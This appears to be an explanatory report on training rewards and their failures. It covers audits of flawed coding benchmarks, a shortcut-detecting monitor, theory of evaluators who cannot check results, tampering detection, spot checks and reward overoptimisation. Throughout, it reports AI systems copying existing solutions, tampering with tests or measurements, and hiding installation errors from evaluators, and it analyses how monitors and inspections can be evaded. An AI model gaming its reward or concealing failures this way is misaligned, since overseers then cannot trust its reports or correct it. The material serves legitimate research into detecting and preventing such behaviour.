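OpenAI found many false negatives in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers widely used to compare models. To remove unfair tasks, three experts had reviewed each one before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

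In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. The tests for one task called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The original fix for one of these tasks repaired three faults, but the description covered only one. The tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

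OpenAI chose tasks that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the full set had serious flaws despite the earlier expert review.

Tests of this kind can also reward memory. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original solution, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. A model whose training data included a solution may reproduce the arbitrary name the tests require, while an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the solution would fail.

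OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This time the problems included false positives, where tests checked too little and incomplete solutions could pass. Human reviewers most often chose this fault, low coverage, for 9.4% of the benchmark. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, so some of that score may not reflect complete, valid solutions.

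### The Qwen Team's attempt to improve test rewards

The Qwen Team assesses verifiers by three qualities. Scalability is whether a verifier can supply rewards cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the reward reflects. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay accurate on varied inputs and as a model learns to score highly. The team thinks each common verifier lacks one of these. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but check only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges are cheap and can consider more of the user's intent, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale. Rating experts as faithful and robust assumes they can see and understand the whole result, which is doubtful for very large programs.

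To make test rewards more faithful, the team built a judge of the tasks, a language model that can open the code, run commands and read the tests. It checks whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests match them. The team compared its verdicts with human ones using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the judge raises false alarms or misses real cases. Different versions of the judge scored 91 to 95 on clarity but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched, and the best result on matching came when the judge could also see the original repair. Matching is harder to assess because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

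The judge also helped explain why models never solved some tasks. Poor tasks were much more common among these than among the tasks models usually solved, so repeated failure was partly a sign of bad tests. When the team trained a model only on tasks that passed the judge, its results improved on two benchmarks and stayed about the same on a third.

Even well-matched tests check only the finished code, so a model can pass by working out the repair, finding a copy of the existing solution, or interfering with the tests. The Qwen Team had closed several known loopholes before training began, and attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average. Attempts that involved looking up solutions made up only 4.3% of the total, but 72% of them passed, compared with 60% of all attempts.

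The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including the commands, the files opened and any use of the internet, and lowers the reward when it finds a suspicious pattern. At intervals during training, another model reviewed recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

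| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total in the last row fell by nearly 8 percentage points while the share of clean solutions rose by 20. A trainer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though about two-fifths of its passes involved a shortcut.

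The improvement may be somewhat smaller than the table indicates, because the monitor used in training was also used to classify solutions as clean. Any shortcut it missed would be counted in the top row. But detected shortcuts fell so much, and clean passes rose so much, that undetected shortcuts would have to be very common to account for the whole gain.

The Qwen Team concludes from this and its other experiments that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. One reason is that stronger models find shortcuts that weaker ones didn't. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the rate of clean solutions dropped sharply. Another reason is that a model stops learning from a reward once it always earns it.

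The evidence comes from programming tasks and the company's own models, so it supports the conclusion less firmly for other kinds of reward. Lean's kernel is a partial exception, since a stronger model can't make an invalid proof valid. But trainers still need a supply of harder theorems, and someone has to check that each new formal statement means what was intended.

### Which goals a machine can check

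A goal suits this kind of reward if someone can specify success in advance, in a form that a program can test or an instrument can measure. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available checks, with formal proof at the top, then software tests and physical measurements, and human judgement and the opinions of models near the bottom. Proof can cover some software as well as mathematics, if programmers can write down exactly what the software must do. Microsoft originally developed Lean for proofs about software.

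Physical measurements let machines check results in chemistry, materials and engineering, but the verifier then includes the instruments and the interpretation of their readings. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose team reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how the compounds had been identified, and a system trained on those identifications would have learned from any mistakes in them.

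Other goals have no definite result that a program can test. A program can confirm that a web page loads, but not that people will find it pleasant to use. Tests can't distinguish a fix that removes the cause of a bug from one that only hides the symptom, and a project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test. Developers increasingly have models judge such questions using written rubrics, which makes the reward depend on opinion again.

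Many outcomes that can be measured in principle take too long to use as rewards in training. Silver and Sutton note that even a drug designed with AI needs real-world trials, which take much longer than developers can usually delay a training run. Developers also can't train a system to prevent disasters by letting it cause real ones, so the reward has to come from simulations or people's predictions.

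Users' reactions are a possible substitute, since users see at least some of the consequences. The Qwen Team collected about 125,000 records of work that senior software engineers had done with a coding assistant, and had a language model classify each reply to the assistant. Leaving aside the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, because satisfied users mostly moved on to the next request. Training that discouraged the behaviour behind negative replies produced a success rate of 28.1% on an internal programming benchmark, compared with 14.8% for ordinary training on the same records. These users were experts, and they often found out quickly whether the code worked. A user who follows poor medical or financial advice may thank the assistant for it and not discover the mistake for years.

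## The case that approval measures appearance when evaluators cannot check

Critics of training on approval argue that when evaluators can't check a result, they tend to err in the same direction, so averaging their ratings helps less than it would if their mistakes were random. The reward then measures how good a result looks, and training makes results look better whether or not they are.

### Missing information, time or skill

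Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that people who rate a chatbot's answer usually haven't seen the web pages it consulted. They therefore can't tell whether the answer left out a warning in those pages.

Evaluators can also lack time. Casper and colleagues note that payment per item gives evaluators a reason to work less thoroughly. Someone with five minutes for a 50-page report can check only a few of its claims, even with every source at hand.

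More time doesn't help evaluators who lack the skill to check the work. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people had unlimited time to find errors in a model's summaries but still missed more than half of the critical ones.

Trainers can supply missing information, as they did for the robot hand, and they can pay evaluators to spend more time. Neither helps an evaluator who can't follow the argument. Casper and colleagues class this inability as a fundamental limit on learning from human feedback. In practice the causes overlap, because an evaluator who has no time to open a file lacks the same information as one who never received it.

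### How an evaluator's beliefs enter the reward

Lang and colleagues describe the problem mathematically. Let s be everything that happened while a system worked on a task, and let G(s) be how good that was by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only an observation, O(s), such as a log of the system's commands. The evaluator then forms a belief, B(s′ | o), which gives a probability to each course of events s′ that might have produced the observation o.

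The evaluator then rates the observation by its expected value under this belief, and chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard training ignores the belief and treats the choice as a verdict on what happened. With enough comparisons, it learns this value for s, up to a constant:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every s′

Two courses of events that leave the same log get the same G_obs, however much their true values differ. Lang and colleagues measure the resulting mistakes with an overestimation error, E⁺, and an underestimation error, E⁻:

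E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy usually leads to many different courses of events, so they average each quantity over the policy's behaviour. J is the average true value, J_obs is the average value to the evaluator, and Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the average errors. They use these averages to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to some other policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better, and evaluators overestimate it more.
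- Overjustification: the policy has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J. It gives evaluators less reason to underestimate it, but achieves less.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who has an hour with a supervisor. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps. In the other definition, "deceptive" refers to the effect on the evaluator's beliefs and doesn't require an intention to deceive.

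Lang and colleagues compare an approval-maximising policy, which has the highest possible J_obs but not the highest J, with a best policy, which has the highest J but not the highest J_obs. They prove that, relative to the best policy, the approval-maximising policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that each state of the world always produces the same observation.

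The proof is short. For any course of events, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

The approval-maximising policy has a higher apparent return (J_obs) and a lower true return (J) than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. This difference equals evaluators' average overestimation minus their average underestimation (Ē⁺ − Ē⁻), so the policy must have a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻, or both. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is called overjustification.

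The theorem also covers DPO, because DPO learns from the same judgements. The theorem doesn't show how often approval and true value diverge, or by how much. It also assumes that evaluators weigh expected values sensibly, and real evaluators may do worse.

### When hiding a failure earns more than reporting it

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The evaluator reads the log, but the agent can discard error messages by adding an instruction to the CUDA command, so that a failure leaves no trace. A successful installation produces the same message with or without this instruction.

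Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Suppose that hiding a failure subtracts another point, because the user would rather know about it, and that CUDA installs successfully half the time. Suppose also that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped after the drivers or to have hidden a failure.

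A visible failure then has a total value of −4. A log that doesn't mention CUDA looks worth −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. Hiding a failure therefore raises its rating by 2 points while lowering its true value by 1. On average, the agent's options are worth:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value (J) | Value to the evaluator (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
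| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The best policy shows errors, but training on the evaluator's choices selects a policy that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average and does not overestimate the policy that shows errors.

The outcome depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. Let p_H be the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent log hiding a failure. The evaluator then values a silent log at 1 − 6p_H, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure whenever p_H is below 5/6. Even an evaluator who is 80% sure that silence hides a failure will therefore teach the agent to hide failures. In general, if hiding a failure loses r points, training favours hiding whenever p_H < 5/(5 + r).

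Lang and colleagues also trained policies on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the policies' behaviour changed at exactly the predicted threshold. This confirms the algebra but doesn't measure how suspicious real people are.

### Why more comparisons don't help

Further comparisons would only confirm the evaluator's mistake, as with the robot hand. In the CUDA example, a hidden failure and a decision to stop leave the same log, so comparing logs cannot distinguish them.

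Lang and colleagues also construct a case where no consistent way of rating observations leads to the best policy. The agent can produce a mediocre result, or attempt a better one that looks the same when it succeeds but occasionally fails visibly. If evaluators rate how the two results look above the visible failure, the agent learns to produce the mediocre result, because that never risks the failure. If they rate the failure higher, the agent learns to seek the failure.

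Trainers might do better if they knew what the evaluator believed, since they could then credit each rating to the events the evaluator had in mind. Lang and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation logs only errors, so an empty log can mean either that it succeeded or that the agent never tried. The best policy is to install NumPy with the default settings, but standard training can't find it, however trusting the evaluator is. If the evaluator is trusting, the agent skips the installation and gets credit because the log shows no errors. If the evaluator is suspicious, the agent turns on a detailed log that the user doesn't want, which is overjustification. When the researchers built the evaluator's beliefs into the reward learning, the agent installed NumPy with the default settings.

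The same correction can fail in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices show only the average value of the two cases. Both are actually worth 11 points, but if the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the choices would fit just as well if success were worth 1 point when the agent was not set to hide errors and 21 when it was. An agent that learned those values would hide its errors.

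Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. Suppose someone changes the true values by an amount G′(s′) for each course of events. The evaluator's choices stay exactly the same if the change averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation o:

Σ B(s′ | o) × G′(s′) = 0

The ambiguity is the set of changes to the values that would leave the evaluator's comparisons the same and could arise from rewards attached to individual states. If the only such change is zero, the comparisons determine the true values up to a constant, and small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the values. Otherwise, no amount of the same kind of feedback can settle which values are right. In four small tests where standard training failed, modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues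 attribute one of those to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works, because nobody could write down a real evaluator's beliefs about every possible course of events. Features also let them represent a lack of skill, since an evaluator may see every line of a proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct.

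In Lang and Forré's framework, the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. Trainers can recover the weights if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough from one observation to another. Suppose an evaluator reads a log and is sure that a program is installed, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent concealed errors. The evaluator's rating equals the value of installation plus half the value of concealment. If the evaluator can see in another case that the program is installed and nothing was concealed, that rating equals the value of installation alone. Subtracting it from the first rating gives half the value of concealment. Trainers can therefore learn more from a mix of clear and unclear cases than from unclear cases alone, but they would need a good model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large AI model and leave that proposal for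 others to test.

### Asking the system what happened

The system may have the information that the evaluator lacks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a proposed sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best.

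Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. A sequence might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but people watching the footage see nothing wrong.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider adding a reporter, a second part that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could do well on those cases:

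- A direct translator works out from the predictor's internal state what is really happening, and reports it in human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

The two reporters give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so perfect training data doesn't favour either. If the data contains human mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. More answers from the same people could therefore favour the wrong reporter. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider a series of richer datasets and training methods, and argue that none rules out the human simulator in the worst case.

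Some later evidence suggests that models can register things they don't report. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 language models while the models were writing them. Every model assigned a lower probability to the text that followed, but almost none could say what had happened. The few that mentioned the anomaly attributed it to something innocent, such as a typo. This evidence is too weak to establish the vault story, because a model can assign text a low probability without representing that someone tampered with it.

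Other researchers have tried to extract knowledge that they know a model has. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models trained to keep secrets. Techniques that used only the models' answers, and others that examined their internal workings, helped auditors uncover the secrets. *MechELK* (2026) includes tests on models that have learned to give wrong answers while retaining knowledge of the right ones. Researchers can check the results of such experiments because they chose what the models would hide, whereas in the vault nobody would know whether the reporter had told the truth.

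Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to draw on a model's knowledge by telling it how reliable its evaluator was. The model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct, and a simulated evaluator gave some reward for accepting wrong answers. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, which no training prompt had done. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

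The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, three of which failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree. The task may also have been fairly easy, because the less suggestible evaluators in training already gave more reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it. And the method requires trainers to know how reliable the feedback is in each case, which they often don't.

### Using several measurements

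Trainers can make it harder for a bad result to look good by measuring the result in several ways. If three checks each pass 20% of bad results and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of bad results will pass all three. But training rewards any action that gets a bad result past all three, so errors that were independent before training may become correlated. Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. In their example of an AI that guards a diamond, they think it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI.

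Using several measurements can also help, because their results can conflict. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to test this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In one, short programs simulate the diamond in the vault. The measurements check for an object as shiny as a diamond, an object as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in a printed list of the contents. In some programs, all three are positive even though the diamond is gone, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. For example, the code may leave behind an equally hard rock and alter the functions that report the shine and the contents.

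The researchers gave their detection methods a trusted set of simple cases, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set in which fake positives were not labelled. One method trains a small classifier on a language model's internal representations to recognise clumsy tampering, which may change some measurements and not others. The researchers then apply the classifier to cases where all the measurements are positive, hoping that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.

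Four methods, including this one, clearly beat simple baselines on the vault programs. Some also helped with two datasets of written text, though they were far from perfect. None helped much with the most realistic dataset, where the measurements are tests of whether a function is correct. The models were poor at predicting the test results, which probably explains much of the failure. The researchers also created the fake positives themselves, so the results don't show whether these methods would catch a model that had learned to tamper through training.

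### Suspicion and spot checks

Defenders of approval can reply that evaluators who discover a few hidden errors will start to distrust a silent log. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if evaluators know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly about it, since J_obs then equals J. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always tries the installation and hides its errors would recognise every silent log as a failure. The evaluator would rate the log −5, and the agent would earn more by showing the error.

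An evaluator who is suspicious but lacks that knowledge can make things worse. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing successfully. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for 1 point, because attempting the CUDA installation and showing any errors averages −2.5. But stopping leaves a silent log, and an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure scores it −4.4. Training then teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

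When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, standard training doesn't lead to the best policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. Trying CUDA and hiding any errors always looks better than stopping, because it leaves the same error-free log as stopping when it fails and earns 11 points when it succeeds.

Spot checks avoid this problem because they show whether a silent log conceals something. Suppose evaluators investigate a random share of silent logs and rate those by what really happened, and training uses the average rating. With the 10% chance of success and the very suspicious evaluator, investigating 36% of silent logs is enough for the policy of stopping to get the highest rating.

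In the original example, where CUDA installs half the time, spot checks have to make hiding a failure less attractive than showing it. Hiding gains 2 points if nobody investigates. Being caught lowers the rating from −2 to −5, a loss of 3 points, so evaluators would have to investigate more than two-thirds of silent logs. If they subtracted a further 17 points for concealment, 10% would be enough. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the general rule from economic models of law enforcement:

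required inspection rate = gain from misbehaving ÷ loss from being caught

Heavy penalties for misbehaviour allow a trainer to inspect less often, but Agarwal and colleagues identify a problem when the auditor is also a model in training. As misbehaviour becomes rare, the auditor gets little reward for looking for it and checks less, so misbehaviour becomes rewarding again. They address this by continually adjusting both models' rewards. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced hallucinations (plausible but wrong answers) on programming problems by up to 52%. Researchers could check the answers to those problems, so the tests don't show whether the method works when nobody can verify the results.

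A penalty also deters a system only if the system encounters it often enough in training to learn from it, and spot checks easily miss rare failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of cases fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The probability is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ for a failure rate f and n independent audits. If 1% of cases fail, a 99% chance requires 459 audits.

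An agent can also fail at a task on some attempts and not others. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent passed one task in all 32 attempts but did damage in 4 of them. An auditor who examined a single attempt would have had an 87.5% chance of seeing no damage. On several other tasks, the researchers saw no damage in eight attempts, but with so few attempts, the true rate of damage could be as high as 37%.

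Evaluators can use their time better by choosing what to inspect. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for finding which of a coding agent's decisions most need a user's attention. But any tool that selects cases may miss important ones, so evaluators still need some random checks to estimate how much it misses.

All these calculations assume that an investigation reveals the truth. That is reasonable when evaluators lack information or time, because they can open the files or spend another day on the problem. When they lack skill, they may investigate a bad result thoroughly and still approve it. If inspectors recognise only half of the concealed failures they examine, they have to inspect twice as often to deter concealment. In the example with the 17-point penalty, if they recognise fewer than one in ten, even inspecting every silent log won't be enough. Trainers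 would also struggle to measure how many failures their inspectors recognise, since they would need a set of cases in which someone already knows the truth.

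## How much optimisation a reward signal can bear

Training on an imperfect reward usually helps at first. The policy stops giving its worst answers, which almost any evaluator would mark down, and the quality of its answers rises along with its score. Researchers disagree about what happens as training continues. If the link between score and quality weakens at a steady rate, developers can measure that rate and stop in time. If the link breaks suddenly, or breaks sooner in more capable systems, developers can infer little about the next training run from past success.

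### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Finding the point where further optimisation lowers true quality is expensive with human judges, because they have to measure quality again at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality, which they called the gold reward, and used the model to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those choices and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others.

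The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward typically climbed too, levelled off and then fell. Two formulas fitted its path:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation.

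In an invented best-of-n case with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2:

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn per prompt | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this example, a developer who draws 22,000 answers per prompt does no better than one who draws six, although the proxy reward is much higher. In general, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Best-of-n rarely gets that far, because few developers would draw the 24 million answers per prompt needed in this example, but reinforcement learning can.

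The gold reward declines more slowly under the second formula. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. But reinforcement learning also covers much more distance for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of distance, the two methods looked much more alike. A KL budget that is safe for one method therefore may not be safe for another.

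The best evidence that the breaking point is predictable is that the best-of-n formula held beyond the data used to choose it. The team chose it when they had data only up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), then extended the experiment to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats), and the gold reward followed the curve. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β.

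A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence against Wang and colleagues' claim that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. The team compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

Output quality also rises and then falls with methods that skip the reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two similar methods, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Runs with a loose limit on KL divergence often produced their best summaries after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The largest model declined least, and with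 one of the methods it hardly declined.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The two curves can nearly match up to the peak and still differ in how steeply they fall afterwards. The existence of a peak is therefore better established than the exact formula.

### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

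Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but they couldn't find a neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence the trainer allows. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit.

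The proof uses a simple model in which the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any prompt. The trainer picks the pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. Two separate arguments then show that the gain is limited.

A KL budget limits how much a policy can gain. If a policy stays within K nats of a starting policy that ignores the rewards, it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. Choosing t to minimise this bound gives a ceiling of σ√(2K). Best-of-n sampling shows why the ceiling has this form. The highest of n draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and picking the best of n answers moves the policy about log n nats from its starting point.

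The second argument concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can't do better than picking the best of the 2pM relevant answers, so the second ceiling is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose a trainer has a million comparisons (M) and 1% of the answers (p) are relevant to a typical prompt. The data then support an optimisation budget (K) of about 9.9 nats and a gain of at most 4.45σ. Doubling the comparisons raises the budget by only 0.7 nats and the maximum gain by about 3%, to 4.60σ. Doubling the maximum gain would take roughly 8 trillion times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

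They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results strongly support diminishing returns of roughly this kind, but the square root is less certain. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit very slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, the square root had a clearer advantage when the labels had no noise.

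The experiment used no human labels and didn't train a policy. It also found each peak by looking at the gold reward, so it measures what a developer could achieve by stopping at exactly the right moment. The theorem doesn't cover comparisons that a trainer chooses along the way, as Asghari and colleagues did.

In this model, a proxy is perfectly calibrated if it gives each answer the best estimate that the comparisons allow. With such a proxy, a bigger KL budget can stop helping but can't hurt. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from proxies that score some answers higher than their data justify.

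### What turns a shortfall into a reversal

Gao and colleagues sort the possible causes with a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect:

- Regressional: the proxy equals true quality plus random noise, and selecting high scores partly selects lucky noise.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches unusual outputs where the proxy no longer tracks quality.
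- Causal: the proxy rewards something that merely accompanies quality. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- Adversarial: the policy manipulates the proxy.

Random noise on its own makes results disappointing but doesn't reverse them. If quality X and noise Z are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score s is

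s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average and an answer that scores 6 is worth 3. The higher-scoring answer is still better, even though its shortfall is larger. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward did fall in their experiments, so they attribute most of the decline to extremal effects. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial effects, and warned that the curves might break down once models could produce them. Wang and colleagues now list agents that rewrite tests and tamper with logs.

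Noise in a proxy can make stricter selection lower the average quality if the size of the noise depends on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality but makes large errors on ordinary answers and none on very good or very bad ones. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors on answers within one standard deviation of the average have a standard deviation of 2. Answers with a proxy score above 0 then have an average quality of 0.56. Raising the threshold to 1 increases the average to 0.74, but raising it to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because most of the answers that score above 3 are ordinary ones with large positive errors. If the threshold rises further, the average slowly increases again but can't exceed 1.

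Kwa and colleagues also prove a more alarming result about heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values become rarer only slowly as they grow. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1 in t³, and that the highest scores are all mistakes. A policy could raise its average score by more than 10 by making 1% of its answers score above 1,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original policy. It could get a similar rise by making one answer in 100,000 score above a million, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its answers would be the same as before, despite the much higher average. A KL penalty can't rule this out, because the divergence needed shrinks toward zero as the errors get more extreme. If high scores became rarer exponentially, with a chance of e^(−t), either shift would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

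Kwa and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by using two open reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and by searching for strings with unusually high rewards. The reward distributions appeared to have light tails. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its starting point and gain almost no reward. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty eventually raises quality without limit. The reversal in Gao's experiments therefore suggests that errors and quality are not independent, although OpenAI's reward models may simply have had heavier tails than the open ones.

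A pass-or-fail test can't produce this particular failure, because its reward never exceeds 1. Some rewards are heavy-tailed for good reason. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, whose profits include rare huge gains and losses. Capping the reward would make it light-tailed, but would also remove the agent's incentive to avoid the largest losses.

### Whether any proxy is safe to maximise

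*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering the expected true reward. In its example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which would be worth more to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a conflict.

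That second proxy fails once the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 but a true reward of 1. Switching from the kitchen robot to the attic robot therefore raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is generally true. If policies can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all of them as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores them all the same. Language models sample their words at random, so the result applies to them. But it shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, and training might never make that change. They call their definition conservative and suggest studying when hackable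 proxies are safe under limited optimisation.

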